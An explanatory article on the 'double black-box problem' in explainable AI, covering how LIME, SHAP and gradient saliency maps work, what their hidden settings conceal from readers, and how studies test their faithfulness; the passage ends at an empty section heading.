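# The double black-box problem: do explanation methods make opaque AI models more trustworthy?

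## What is the double black-box problem?

The double black-box problem is an objection to explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds methods for making AI outputs understandable to people. Many AI models are black boxes, meaning that users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the workings in between. XAI researchers respond with explanation methods, which produce explanations of a model or of one of its outputs. According to the objection, such a method is itself opaque to the person who relies on it, and its reliability is unclear, so the user has to trust the method as well as the model.

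Suppose a radiologist is reading a prostate MRI scan. Software gives the scan a cancer score of 0.87 and overlays a heat map with a red patch near the edge of the gland. The score comes from a neural network, a model whose behaviour depends on a very large number of parameters, which are numerical settings that a computer adjusted during training. The heat map comes from a further calculation on top of the network. *Utilization of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer detection* describes such maps as a way to indicate which regions of the image most influenced the output. The radiologist can't check either the score or the map at her desk. A biopsy may eventually show whether the score was right, but not whether the red patch was the reason for it.

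That gap matters because a model can be right for a bad reason. The World Economic Forum's *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want it to* (2022) describes a model that relied on a mark that happened to appear on the cancer-positive images. In a clinic where the images carry no such mark, the model could miss cancers. A heat map that matched the model's workings would light up the mark, and the radiologist would know to disregard the score. A heat map that lit up the gland instead would look medically sound and hide the fault. Researchers would say this second map lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but has no comparable way to judge faithfulness.

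### Where opacity comes from

Opacity is the property of being a black box to a given person, so the same model may be opaque to one person but not to another. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers from universities and technology companies, distinguishes three kinds of people who might face a black box. A developer may be unable to follow the computation, a scientist may not know what scientific idea (if any) lies behind it, and a lay user may be unable to make sense of it in everyday terms.

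A model can be opaque because it is secret, because the person using it lacks the skill to understand it, or because it is too complex. The maker of the prostate software may treat its network as a trade secret, so that the hospital can only submit scans and receive scores. Disclosing the network would solve that problem, but it would do little for a radiologist who has never learned to read code. She would need training or help from a trained colleague. Neither disclosure nor training removes the opacity that comes from complexity. Neural networks have so many parameters that, as *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) observes, people often regard them as black boxes even with full access to the parameters.

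A network and the method that explains it can be opaque for different reasons. The best-known explanation methods are public and have open code, and an engineer can work through their steps in a way that nobody can work through a large network. For the radiologist, the network is opaque mainly because it is complex, while the heat map is opaque mainly because she lacks the skill to follow how the software produced it. The phrase "double black box" is slightly misleading because it suggests two boxes of the same kind.

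### What explainable AI set out to do

Some programs could explain their outputs before explainable AI had a name. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, could report which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Neural networks contain no such rules, and demand for explanations grew as they spread. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. Afroogh and colleagues credit it with turning scattered ideas into a formal research effort, and they note that its stated central objective was users' trust. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year, which they say made explanation a matter of legal compliance as well. According to *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* (2021), explainability was by then apparently the most common concept in regulatory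 guidelines on AI around the world.

The DARPA programme also shaped which kind of explanation researchers pursued. A post hoc explanation, such as the radiologist's heat map, comes from a separate procedure run after the model has been trained. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, is simple enough for a person to read directly and needs no separate explanation method. Afroogh and colleagues argue that the programme made post hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable models as something of an afterthought.

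*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) makes the same distinction based on what the data scientist has to work with. In "explanation by design", she has the training data and builds the model together with its explanation. In "black box explanation", she has only the decisions of a model that somebody else built and must reconstruct the reasons from them. The paper treats this reconstruction as the harder task, especially when she cannot query the model at will. The double black-box problem is about post hoc explanation. A rule list that a doctor can read from top to bottom needs no separate explanation procedure that could itself be doubted, though whether readable models can replace neural networks is disputed.

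Explanations also differ in how much they cover. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, written with health care in mind, calls an explanation local if it concerns why one input received its output, and global if it concerns the behaviour of the model as a whole. The heat map is local because it concerns only this scan. One way to get a global explanation is to train a set of simple rules to imitate the black box's decisions. According to *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, the resulting rules are often either too crude to match the model or too complicated to help anyone. Local explanations avoid that difficulty because each covers only one decision. But a radiologist who has studied a hundred heat maps then has a hundred separate explanations, none of which establishes how the model will handle the next scan.

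### Two claims in one objection

A direct statement of the problem appears in *Towards responsible AI for education* (2025). It names three widely used post hoc methods, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and warns that their own process of generating explanations "can be opaque, unstable, or unfaithful". The three adjectives do different work. An explanation is unstable or unfaithful because of how the method behaves, whoever is looking at it. A process is opaque to somebody. So the objection contains two claims, and it helps to keep them apart:

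- The claim about the method is that its reliability is unclear: research has not established how far its explanations match the models they explain.
- The claim about people is that users cannot tell whether the method is reliable.

Afroogh and colleagues support the claim about the method with an argument from definitions. Many post hoc methods build a simpler stand-in for the black box and present it as the explanation. If the stand-in matched the original exactly, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. The stand-in must therefore differ from the original, and so, they conclude, the explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This conclusion doesn't follow, because the size of the difference can be measured, just as surveyors can state the margin of error of a road map that leaves out most of the landscape. The argument does show that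 a stand-in always leaves something out, so somebody has to measure how much. The field has been slow to develop such measurements. In 2025, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* found that no standardised metrics existed for evaluating XAI and therefore proposed a 14-item checklist.

The claim about people has had less attention. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) sorted the field's early methods by the problem each one addressed, and found no work that seriously tried to quantify how comprehensible an explanation is to a human. According to the survey, such a measure would have to account for the person's expertise and the time available. The claim also concerns more than comprehension, since a radiologist may understand what a red patch is supposed to mean and still not know whether to believe it.

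Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a laboratory builds thousands of test cases in which it knows the real reason for each output, and a heat-map method recovers that reason nearly every time. The method's reliability is then clear, at least for models like those in the tests, so the claim about the method fails. The claim about people still holds for a radiologist who has never heard of the tests and sees the same red patch as before. Now suppose an engineer uses a method with a mixed and disputed record. She trains a small copy of her model to depend on a mark she has planted in the images, then checks whether the method finds it. She can now tell how the method performs in her own case, although its general reliability is still unclear. But if nobody can find out whether a method works, users can't either, so the claim about people follows from the claim about the method.

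The distinction also matters for replies to the objection. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), a defence of the field, treats the possible unreliability of XAI techniques and their unsuitability for some users as separate criticisms. On unreliability, it concedes that noise and deliberate attacks can fool the techniques, and that a method that approximates a model may differ from it. It answers that every technology can fail, and that a technique remains useful as long as people are aware of its failures and know how to counter them. This is a good answer for the engineer with her planted mark, but it assumes that the radiologist is aware of the failures, which the claim about people denies.

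It is unclear who coined "double black-box problem" in this sense, but the idea is some years old. In TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin described post hoc explanation as making a second model to explain the first black box, and said the explanations were often unreliable. Afroogh and colleagues use a similar phrase, "the black-box of XAI per se", but they are criticizing XAI researchers for pursuing incompatible goals and using inconsistent terms. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* uses "doubly black-box" for a model that its user can access only through a programming interface or whose algorithm the user does not fully understand. In *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks (2025) uses the term for opaque AI inside national-security agencies that are themselves secret.

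### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

On the usual view, the purpose of explaining a black box is to make people trust it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* that trust should be separated from trustworthiness. Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. A system is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Either can exist without the other. A judge may greatly trust a risk-assessment program that is racist, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that has an excellent record.

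Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness using two conditions. A system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there, and if the person would be justified in believing that it does, if she came to believe it. The second condition makes trustworthiness relative to people. In their example, a new cancer-detection system is trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to his friend the oncologist, who has no insight into it. Explanations are supposed to help because an accurate one could give the oncologist the justification she lacks.

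How serious the double black-box problem looks depends partly on an old dispute in the theory of knowledge about what justifies a belief. Kästner and colleagues take an internalist view, on which only grounds available to the believer can justify a belief. On this view, even an accurate heat map does little for an oncologist who has no grounds, such as a regulator's approval, for thinking it accurate. The claim about people is then enough to undermine the explanation, even if the method is excellent. An externalist, who holds that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable, would worry only about the claim about the method.

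Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, offer another defense of the link between explanation and trust. They take trusting a system to mean relying on it without monitoring it. They argue that an explanation can foster trust by justifying the belief that a medical AI is trustworthy, which reduces the need to monitor it. The double black-box problem challenges the claim that explanations reduce the need for monitoring, because a doctor may have to monitor the explanations instead of the AI.

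Reliance is a behavior, which researchers measure by whether users follow the system's output. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe two ways reliance can go wrong. Users may follow the system when it is wrong (overreliance, which they call overtrust) or ignore it when it is right (disuse). Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong.

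A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose the prostate software is right on 90 scans out of 100. A radiologist who always follows it makes ten mistakes. One with perfectly calibrated trust follows it on the 90 scans it gets right and overrules it on the other ten. Suppose also that heat maps persuade a wary colleague to follow the software on 95 scans instead of 80. A questionnaire would probably register his increased trust, but whether his patients are better off depends on how many of those 15 additional scans the software got right.

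Much of the literature has nevertheless aimed at trust itself. Kästner and colleagues call the underlying assumption the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They quote a dozen papers that assert some version of it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of work on AI ethics, found the same assumption in many of the papers it covered, but unclear evidence about when it holds. It also found that the papers rarely discussed whether the explanations themselves were accurate or reliable.

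Other researchers state the aim more carefully. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review of the field, cites three motivations for XAI: to make systems more trustworthy, to increase trust in those that are trustworthy, and to increase distrust in those that are not. Visser and colleagues observe that the 2016 paper that introduced LIME already demonstrated the third use, with an explanation that exposed a model's faulty reasoning, but still described the goal in general terms as getting people to trust machine learning.

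If explanations are also meant to support distrust, they can be expected to sometimes fail to raise trust. Kästner and colleagues offer three possible reasons for such failures. The user may already trust the system fully. The explanation may reveal a real defect, in which case trust should fall. Or the user may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system, so their trust stays the same.

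The last of these is close to the double black-box problem but milder, since it assumes that an explanation will not change a user's trust if she cannot judge it. She may instead find the explanation persuasive. The clinical study *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases in which a convincing explanation produces unwarranted trust, even when the advice is incorrect. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that persuasive heat maps can mask a model's failures and make clinicians overconfident. The double black-box problem is therefore compatible with the simple form of the explainability-trust hypothesis. A radiologist may well trust the software more because of a red patch she cannot check, including on scans where the software is wrong.

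## What does an explanation method hide from the person who reads it?

Whoever built the software had to make several choices before it could calculate the red patch on the radiologist's screen, and she sees none of them. These choices matter even when the method works exactly as intended, because two reasonable settings can produce different maps of the same scan.

LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency maps involve such choices at different points. All three produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. A feature may be an applicant's income, a word in a document or a patch of an image. A saliency map shows the feature attribution for an image as highlighted regions.

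### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the inside of a model, only the ability to query it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. To explain the score of a single scan, the software takes four steps:

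1. It divides the scan into patches of similar pixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original scan.
4. It fits a small linear model, which predicts the score by adding up one number for each patch that a copy retains. Those numbers are the explanation.

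In symbols, LIME chooses the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches the copy keeps. L adds up the squared differences between the black box's scores and the linear model's predictions. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the explanation to K patches or words. The weight of a copy is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original x and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

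The radiologist never sees σ, but it can determine what the map shows. Suppose a very simple network outputs 1 if a scan contains at least one of two suspicious patches, and 0 otherwise. Her scan contains both. If σ is small enough, only copies missing a single patch matter. Greying out either suspicious patch alone leaves the output at 1, so both patches get 0 and the map is blank. If σ is large, copies missing both suspicious patches count too, and each patch gets about 0.5. Both maps describe the network correctly, because removing one suspicious patch doesn't change the output but removing both does.

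LIME also hides its sampling from the reader. A scan with 50 patches has more than a quadrillion possible altered copies, and the software tries perhaps a few thousand. Two runs on the same scan will draw different copies and may return different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to keep this noise small, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The explanation also leaves out any relevant patches beyond the limit K, so if K is 10 and 15 patches matter, five do not appear.

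Dividing the image into patches also restricts what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. The sepia tone covers the whole photograph, so the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the model's output. A prostate network that had learned to recognise the overall brightness of one hospital's scanner would pose the same problem, yet the software might still highlight a few patches.

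Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the linear model matches the black box on the altered copies, and showing the user the result. This would expose a bad fit, but not a questionable choice of neighbourhood. In the example of the two patches, the blank map fits the nearby copies perfectly.

Some readers can recover much of what LIME leaves out. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Anyone with the training data could confirm the problem by counting words. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer can treat the explanation as a lead and check it by other means, such as counting words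 in the training data, which the radiologist does not have.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) replaces some of LIME's discretionary choices with a theorem. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) object that LIME's weights are rules of thumb. They instead use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team, and the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output as the winnings.

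The calculation starts with no features known and adds them one at a time, noting how much the expected output changes as each one enters. The change may depend on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order of entry. For feature i it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is what feature i adds to them. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

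Lundberg and Lee prove that only one additive attribution has three properties. The features' attributions and the average output must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its attribution must not fall. This result holds only for a given way of representing an absent feature, and the theorem does not determine which way to use. It therefore does not prove that each output has one correct explanation.

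Most models cannot run when a value such as income is missing, so the software has to fill it in. It can draw missing values from cases that match the known features, which is the conditional approach, or from the data at large, as though the missing features were independent of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally, then offer independence as an optional assumption to simplify the computation. A further simplification assumes that the model is linear and replaces each missing value with an average. A chart labelled "SHAP values" could be based on any of these approaches.

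Shapley values also have a sampling problem, as LIME does. A model with 30 features has more than a billion sets S. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, so software usually approximates them. One approximation, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model to altered copies as LIME does, but weights the copies differently. LIME's weights shrink as a copy gets further from the original. For a model with 15 features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 1/15 to a copy with one feature missing or only one left, but about 0.00004 to a copy with seven left. The same altered copies can therefore lead to different explanations, depending on which weights the software uses.

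### Two correct explanations of one loan decision

A SHAP explanation can depend heavily on how absent features are treated, as a small loan model shows. The model reads two features, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs the value of A, ignoring B. In the data, A and B are always equal and each is 1 half the time, so the average output is 0.5. An applicant with A = B = 1 gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference between the two features.

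| | Absent features drawn independently | Absent features drawn conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only A known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only B known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Shapley value of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

The two columns differ only in the row where B alone is known. Under independent drawing, the software fills in A from all applicants, half of whom have A = 0, so learning B changes nothing. Under conditional drawing, it fills in A from applicants who share B = 1, all of whom have A = 1, so learning B determines the output.

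The features can enter in two orders. With independent drawing, A adds 0.5 in both orders and B adds nothing, so A averages 0.5 and B averages 0. With conditional drawing, whichever feature enters first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25. Both columns are correct Shapley values.

The independent values show which feature the model uses, while the conditional values show how much each feature reveals about the output, whether or not the model reads it. An applicant who wants to know whether changing B alone would alter her result needs the independent values, and an independent value of zero for B means that it would not. An auditor might need the conditional values. Suppose B records membership of an ethnic group and A is another fact that matches it exactly. The model never reads B, yet it approves every member of one group and no member of the other. A lender could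 truthfully present the zero for B as showing that the model ignores ethnicity, and an applicant could easily conclude that ethnicity has no connection with the decisions.

Neither approach is better for every purpose. A second model that uses B but not A would give every real applicant the same output as the first model. Its conditional values would also be 0.25 and 0.25, so these values cannot show which feature either model uses. Independent values do distinguish the models, but only because the software tests both models on applicants with A = 1 and B = 0, who do not exist. This is harmless for a model this simple, but a complicated model may behave erratically on inputs unlike its training data, and that behaviour would then affect the explanation of an ordinary case.

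In real data, features are rarely identical but often related, such as income and rent, or age and length of employment. The two sets of values will usually differ less than they do here, but the applicant will still see one bar chart, with no indication of which question it addresses.

### Gradient saliency maps

LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone, while gradient methods need access to the network itself. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presents an early gradient method, which computes a saliency map for a given image and class, such as "cancer".

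For each pixel xⱼ, the software computes the slope ∂f/∂xⱼ, the rate at which the score f would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The software then typically discards the plus and minus signs, converts the sizes into colours and lays the result over the image. Without the signs, a radiologist cannot tell whether brightening a red area would raise or lower the cancer score.

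A slope only describes the effect of a tiny change. Another network might score an image by adding the strengths of two suspicious patches, each between 0 and 1, and capping the total at 1. If both patches are at full strength, the total is 2 and the score is 1. Dimming either patch slightly leaves the score at 1, so every slope is zero and the map is blank, even though the score would be 0 without the two patches.

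Some methods avoid this difficulty by comparing the image with a baseline, a reference image that stands for the absence of information. DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee include in their survey of attribution methods, divides the difference between the actual image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. The choice of baseline is then a setting hidden from the reader. Suppose a developer picks a black image, and a tumour shows up on the scan as a black area. The tumour's pixels do not differ from the baseline, so they get no credit, however much the network depends on them. Lundberg and Lee describe the reference value as "chosen by the user", but that user is the person who runs the method, and the radiologist who uses the explanation has no say in the choice.

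Smoothing affects the map's appearance most directly. Slopes can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, so an untreated map may look like scattered dots. Developers can blur it, or add random noise to several copies of the image and average their maps. More smoothing produces a tidier patch, but the reader cannot tell from the finished map how much of the tidiness comes from the network. The colour scale can also mislead. If the software stretches every map so that its strongest pixel is bright red, every scan gets a red area, even if no pixel in it matters much.

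One clear advantage of gradient methods is that their result follows from a formula. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats them as faithful by design, and contrasts them with methods that search for a good explanation and may fail to find one. Gradient methods are faithful in the narrow sense that a correctly computed slope describes the slope accurately. But a radiologist who sees a red patch probably takes it to mark the reason for the score, and the blank map above shows that the slope may not reveal that reason.

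### Three kinds of opacity

An explanation method can be opaque to a reader who cannot follow how it works, even if its algorithm is public. The radiologist cannot follow how any of the methods above work, though training could change that.

Undisclosed settings are a separate problem, even for experts. A statistician who knows the Shapley formula still cannot tell from a bar chart how the software filled in the absent features. Bove and colleagues observe that users may not understand a method's settings, or even know they exist, although the settings can greatly change the explanation. They add that two programs may implement supposedly the same Shapley calculation differently, and that LIME and SHAP can be expected to disagree even when both are faithful, because they rest on different assumptions.

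Disclosure would be easy, since a line under the chart could state the baseline or the treatment of absent features. But whoever runs the method may have reasons not to add it. Bove and colleagues warn that where the interests of the organisation and the user conflict, the organisation can pick whichever explanation suits it. Even a full list of settings would only partly protect the loan applicant, because somebody on her side would also need to query the model to find out whether other settings give a different explanation.

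A method may also be a trained network, such as a language model trained to describe how another model works. Such a method would be opaque because of its complexity, just like the model it explains, so the name "double black box" fits this case exactly.

### What readers overlook

This may matter little in practice if readers sense that an explanation is limited and don't draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online platform. Four in five reported little or no knowledge of machine learning.

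The researchers used two models that are simple enough to read directly, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a decision tree. Both predicted a person's risk of disease from features such as glucose level and body-mass index (BMI). Because the models were readable, the researchers could guarantee that every explanation was faithful, so any misunderstanding had to arise between the explanation and its reader. About half the participants worked with each model. Everyone saw four kinds of explanation:

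- a chart of how important each feature is to the model overall;
- a plot of how the output changes as two features vary;
- a counterfactual, which states a small change to the input that would have altered the output;
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other. For example, the importance chart showed how much the model depended on BMI, but not whether a higher BMI raised or lowered the predicted risk. The correct answer to the statement that raising BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk was therefore "impossible to infer".

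On the statements that the explanations settled, 85% of participants answered correctly with the two-feature plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations left open, with 39% correct for the counterfactual and significantly fewer for the other three. Guessing at random among the three answers would yield about 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times.

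Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion from the importance chart were more confident than those who recognised that the chart did not settle the question. Participants also rated the importance chart and the two-feature plot as the easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that readers are most likely to over-interpret the explanations they find easy.

That conclusion calls for caution because participants judged only one unsupported statement per explanation, and some statements may have been harder to recognize as unsupported than others. Participants may also have answered from prior knowledge without consulting the chart, since many people know that a high BMI goes with a greater risk of diabetes. Still, a radiologist brings far more prior knowledge to a heat map and may also fill its gaps with what she already believes. The wide difference between the two types of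 statement is more secure than the ranking of the four explanations because it appeared for all four.

Participants with more education were slightly better at recognizing what an explanation left out. Self-reported knowledge of machine learning had no significant effect, but only seven of the 200 participants claimed even moderate knowledge, so we can infer little about experts from the study. It also did not test LIME, SHAP or heat maps of neural networks. Readers would face the same temptation to over-interpret those explanations, which might also be unfaithful to the model.

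### What builders overlook

If readers cannot see a method's limits, the people who build the explanation could point them out. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) examined how well builders do this. The 124 participants were students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning, and most had some work experience. Each designed explanations for a hypothetical smartphone device that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device's network grades retinal images from 0 to 4. The task took about eight hours and followed two lectures and a lab session on explanation techniques.

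The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of six policies to comply with. Half were a single sentence, and half added a detailed list of requirements. Some policies included a purpose, either supporting collaboration between people and AI or preserving human dignity, and others included none. All six required explanations to be clear and accessible, and the detailed ones also required language at an eighth-grade reading level for untrained users.

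Almost all the designs (98%) explained individual results by highlighting parts of the retinal image. Most participants (63%) used Anchors, a method that looks for parts of an input sufficient to produce the output, while 19% used LIME and 8% used SHAP. Many gave no guidance on interpreting the highlighted image. Yet 81% of participants said their explanations were for medical professionals, and 48% said they were for patients.

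The researchers judged that 68% of the designs explained individual results in a way that at least a machine-learning expert could follow. They judged only 2% clear and accessible to the intended users, and the detailed policy made no detectable difference. Thirty-one participants claimed to show that they had met the clear-language requirement, and the researchers agreed with two of them. A few participants misunderstood the methods. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

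The 2% figure reflects only the judgement of the researchers, who acknowledge that they may be more critical than ordinary users. No nurses or patients took part. The participants were students completing coursework, and Anchors was probably popular partly because the lab session had taught it. The study still casts doubt on the hope that builders will compensate for what readers miss. These participants had recently studied explanation methods and had been told to write for laypeople, but they mostly handed over the output of a standard software library.

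Participants were much more likely to describe the system's limitations and possible misuse when their policy specifically required it, though many still did not comply. A rule that names the settings people must disclose might therefore achieve more than a general demand for clarity.

Interviews with practitioners point to similar trouble outside the classroom. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, spoke to 17 people, mostly at start-ups and other organisations with limited resources. A consultancy used Shapley values to increase its customers' trust, but found customers did not know how to interpret them. A company that makes diagnostic tools for pets adopted LIME for internal use, but found it unhelpful for its products' users. Technical staff may not do much better. Hopkins and Booth cite an earlier study in which data scientists at a large technology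 company trusted such tools too much and generally could not explain what the visualisations showed.

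## How reliable are explanation methods when they are tested?

Researchers have no correct heat map to check the radiologist's against, because they don't know the network's real reasons for a cancer score of 0.87. If they did, they would not need an explanation method. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this lack of a standard for explanations the ground-truth problem. They also cite the complaint that developers, lacking this standard, pick a property, build a method that maximises it, and then compare the method on that property with rivals designed for other purposes.

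Researchers usually have no correct explanation to check against, so they test explanation methods in three main ways. They delete the features that an explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes, scramble the model and see whether the explanation changes, or build a task in which they know the cause of the output in advance and see whether the explanation identifies it.

### Deleting the important features

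In a deletion test, researchers grey out the patches that a heat map ranks highest and run the network again. A large drop in the cancer score suggests that the map highlighted what the network was using, while little change suggests that it didn't. The test takes little compute and requires only the ability to query the model.

Both results can mislead. A scan with grey squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because of the squares rather than what they cover. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) searched for image regions whose blurring would suppress a network's output, and found that this kind of search has a strong tendency to pick out artefacts of the network. Such artefacts are part of how the network behaves, but they may have little to do with how it handles ordinary images. The score may also stay the same when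 the map is right. In the earlier LIME example, greying out either suspicious patch alone left the output at 1, so a map that correctly marked one of them would appear to fail.

A variant called Remove and Retrain addresses the strangeness of the altered images by retraining the model with the features removed. But the retrained model is a new model that may have learned to use whatever was left, so the result shows how much the deleted features matter for the task, which may differ from how much the original model relied on them. Retraining also requires access to the model, and Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people often turn to post hoc explanations because they lack that access.

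### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the image the same and changed the network. They reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed.

Adebayo and colleagues removed the learning in two ways. In the parameter test, they replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and drew a new explanation map at each stage. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Because the labels were random, this network could do no better than guess on new images. They compare this to randomly reassigning diagnoses to CT scans. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have explained the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

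Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which draws a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided BackProp, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, failed. In the parameter test, its maps hardly changed no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided BackProp and Grad-CAM, also failed. The maps from the failing methods closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

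The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. This method adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The plus and minus signs, however, became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Software often discards the signs before colouring the map, which would hide the one clear difference between a trained network and a randomised one.

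These findings are evidence against judging maps by eye, since Guided BackProp produces more attractive maps than plain gradients. Good results on the usual metrics don't guarantee a pass either. Some of the methods that failed had performed better than others on those metrics, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review.

Passing the parameter test shows, by itself, only that a method's maps depend on the model. A program that fed a network's parameters into a random-number generator and painted the resulting noise over the scan would pass, because any change to the parameters would produce new noise. Researchers still sometimes read more into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to a new image classifier and found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. The paper says this suggests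 that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that an explanation method can fail a randomisation test without being at fault, because the model may still make meaningful predictions after some randomisation. Similar explanations before and after may then be correct.

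### Planting a known cause

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) developed and tested a version of this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One dataset in the original study consists of handwritten digits on a blank background. A good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. But a random network may also respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else, so the two maps could look alike even if both were accurate.

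Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which they knew what the saliency maps should show. They took images of digits and added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, and each reached 99% accuracy. For the same image, the first network's map should highlight the digit and the second's should highlight the added shape. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the correct part in the examples shown, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

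The researchers also paired small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, so that only one photograph in each pair determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy. Both methods again highlighted the relevant photograph, whereas the maps for a random network highlighted both photographs. Guided BackProp had passed the same general kind of test that it failed three years earlier.

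Planted causes come closest of the substitutes to supplying the missing answer. The evidence is fairly thin, though, since it covers two methods and consists largely of sample maps that readers inspect by eye. The tasks are also easy in one important respect, because the relevant and irrelevant objects are in different places. A method that can distinguish an espresso from a baboon might still fail to reveal that a prostate network relies on tissue texture or the scan's overall brightness.

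The two studies are compatible, because Guided BackProp can find the relevant object in some tasks and also produce a convincing map for a network that has learned nothing. A radiologist looking at a single map cannot tell whether it shows the relevant object or comes from such a network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation tests may be too weak to rank methods, and suggest comparing methods on specially built tasks instead.

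### Structure in untrained networks

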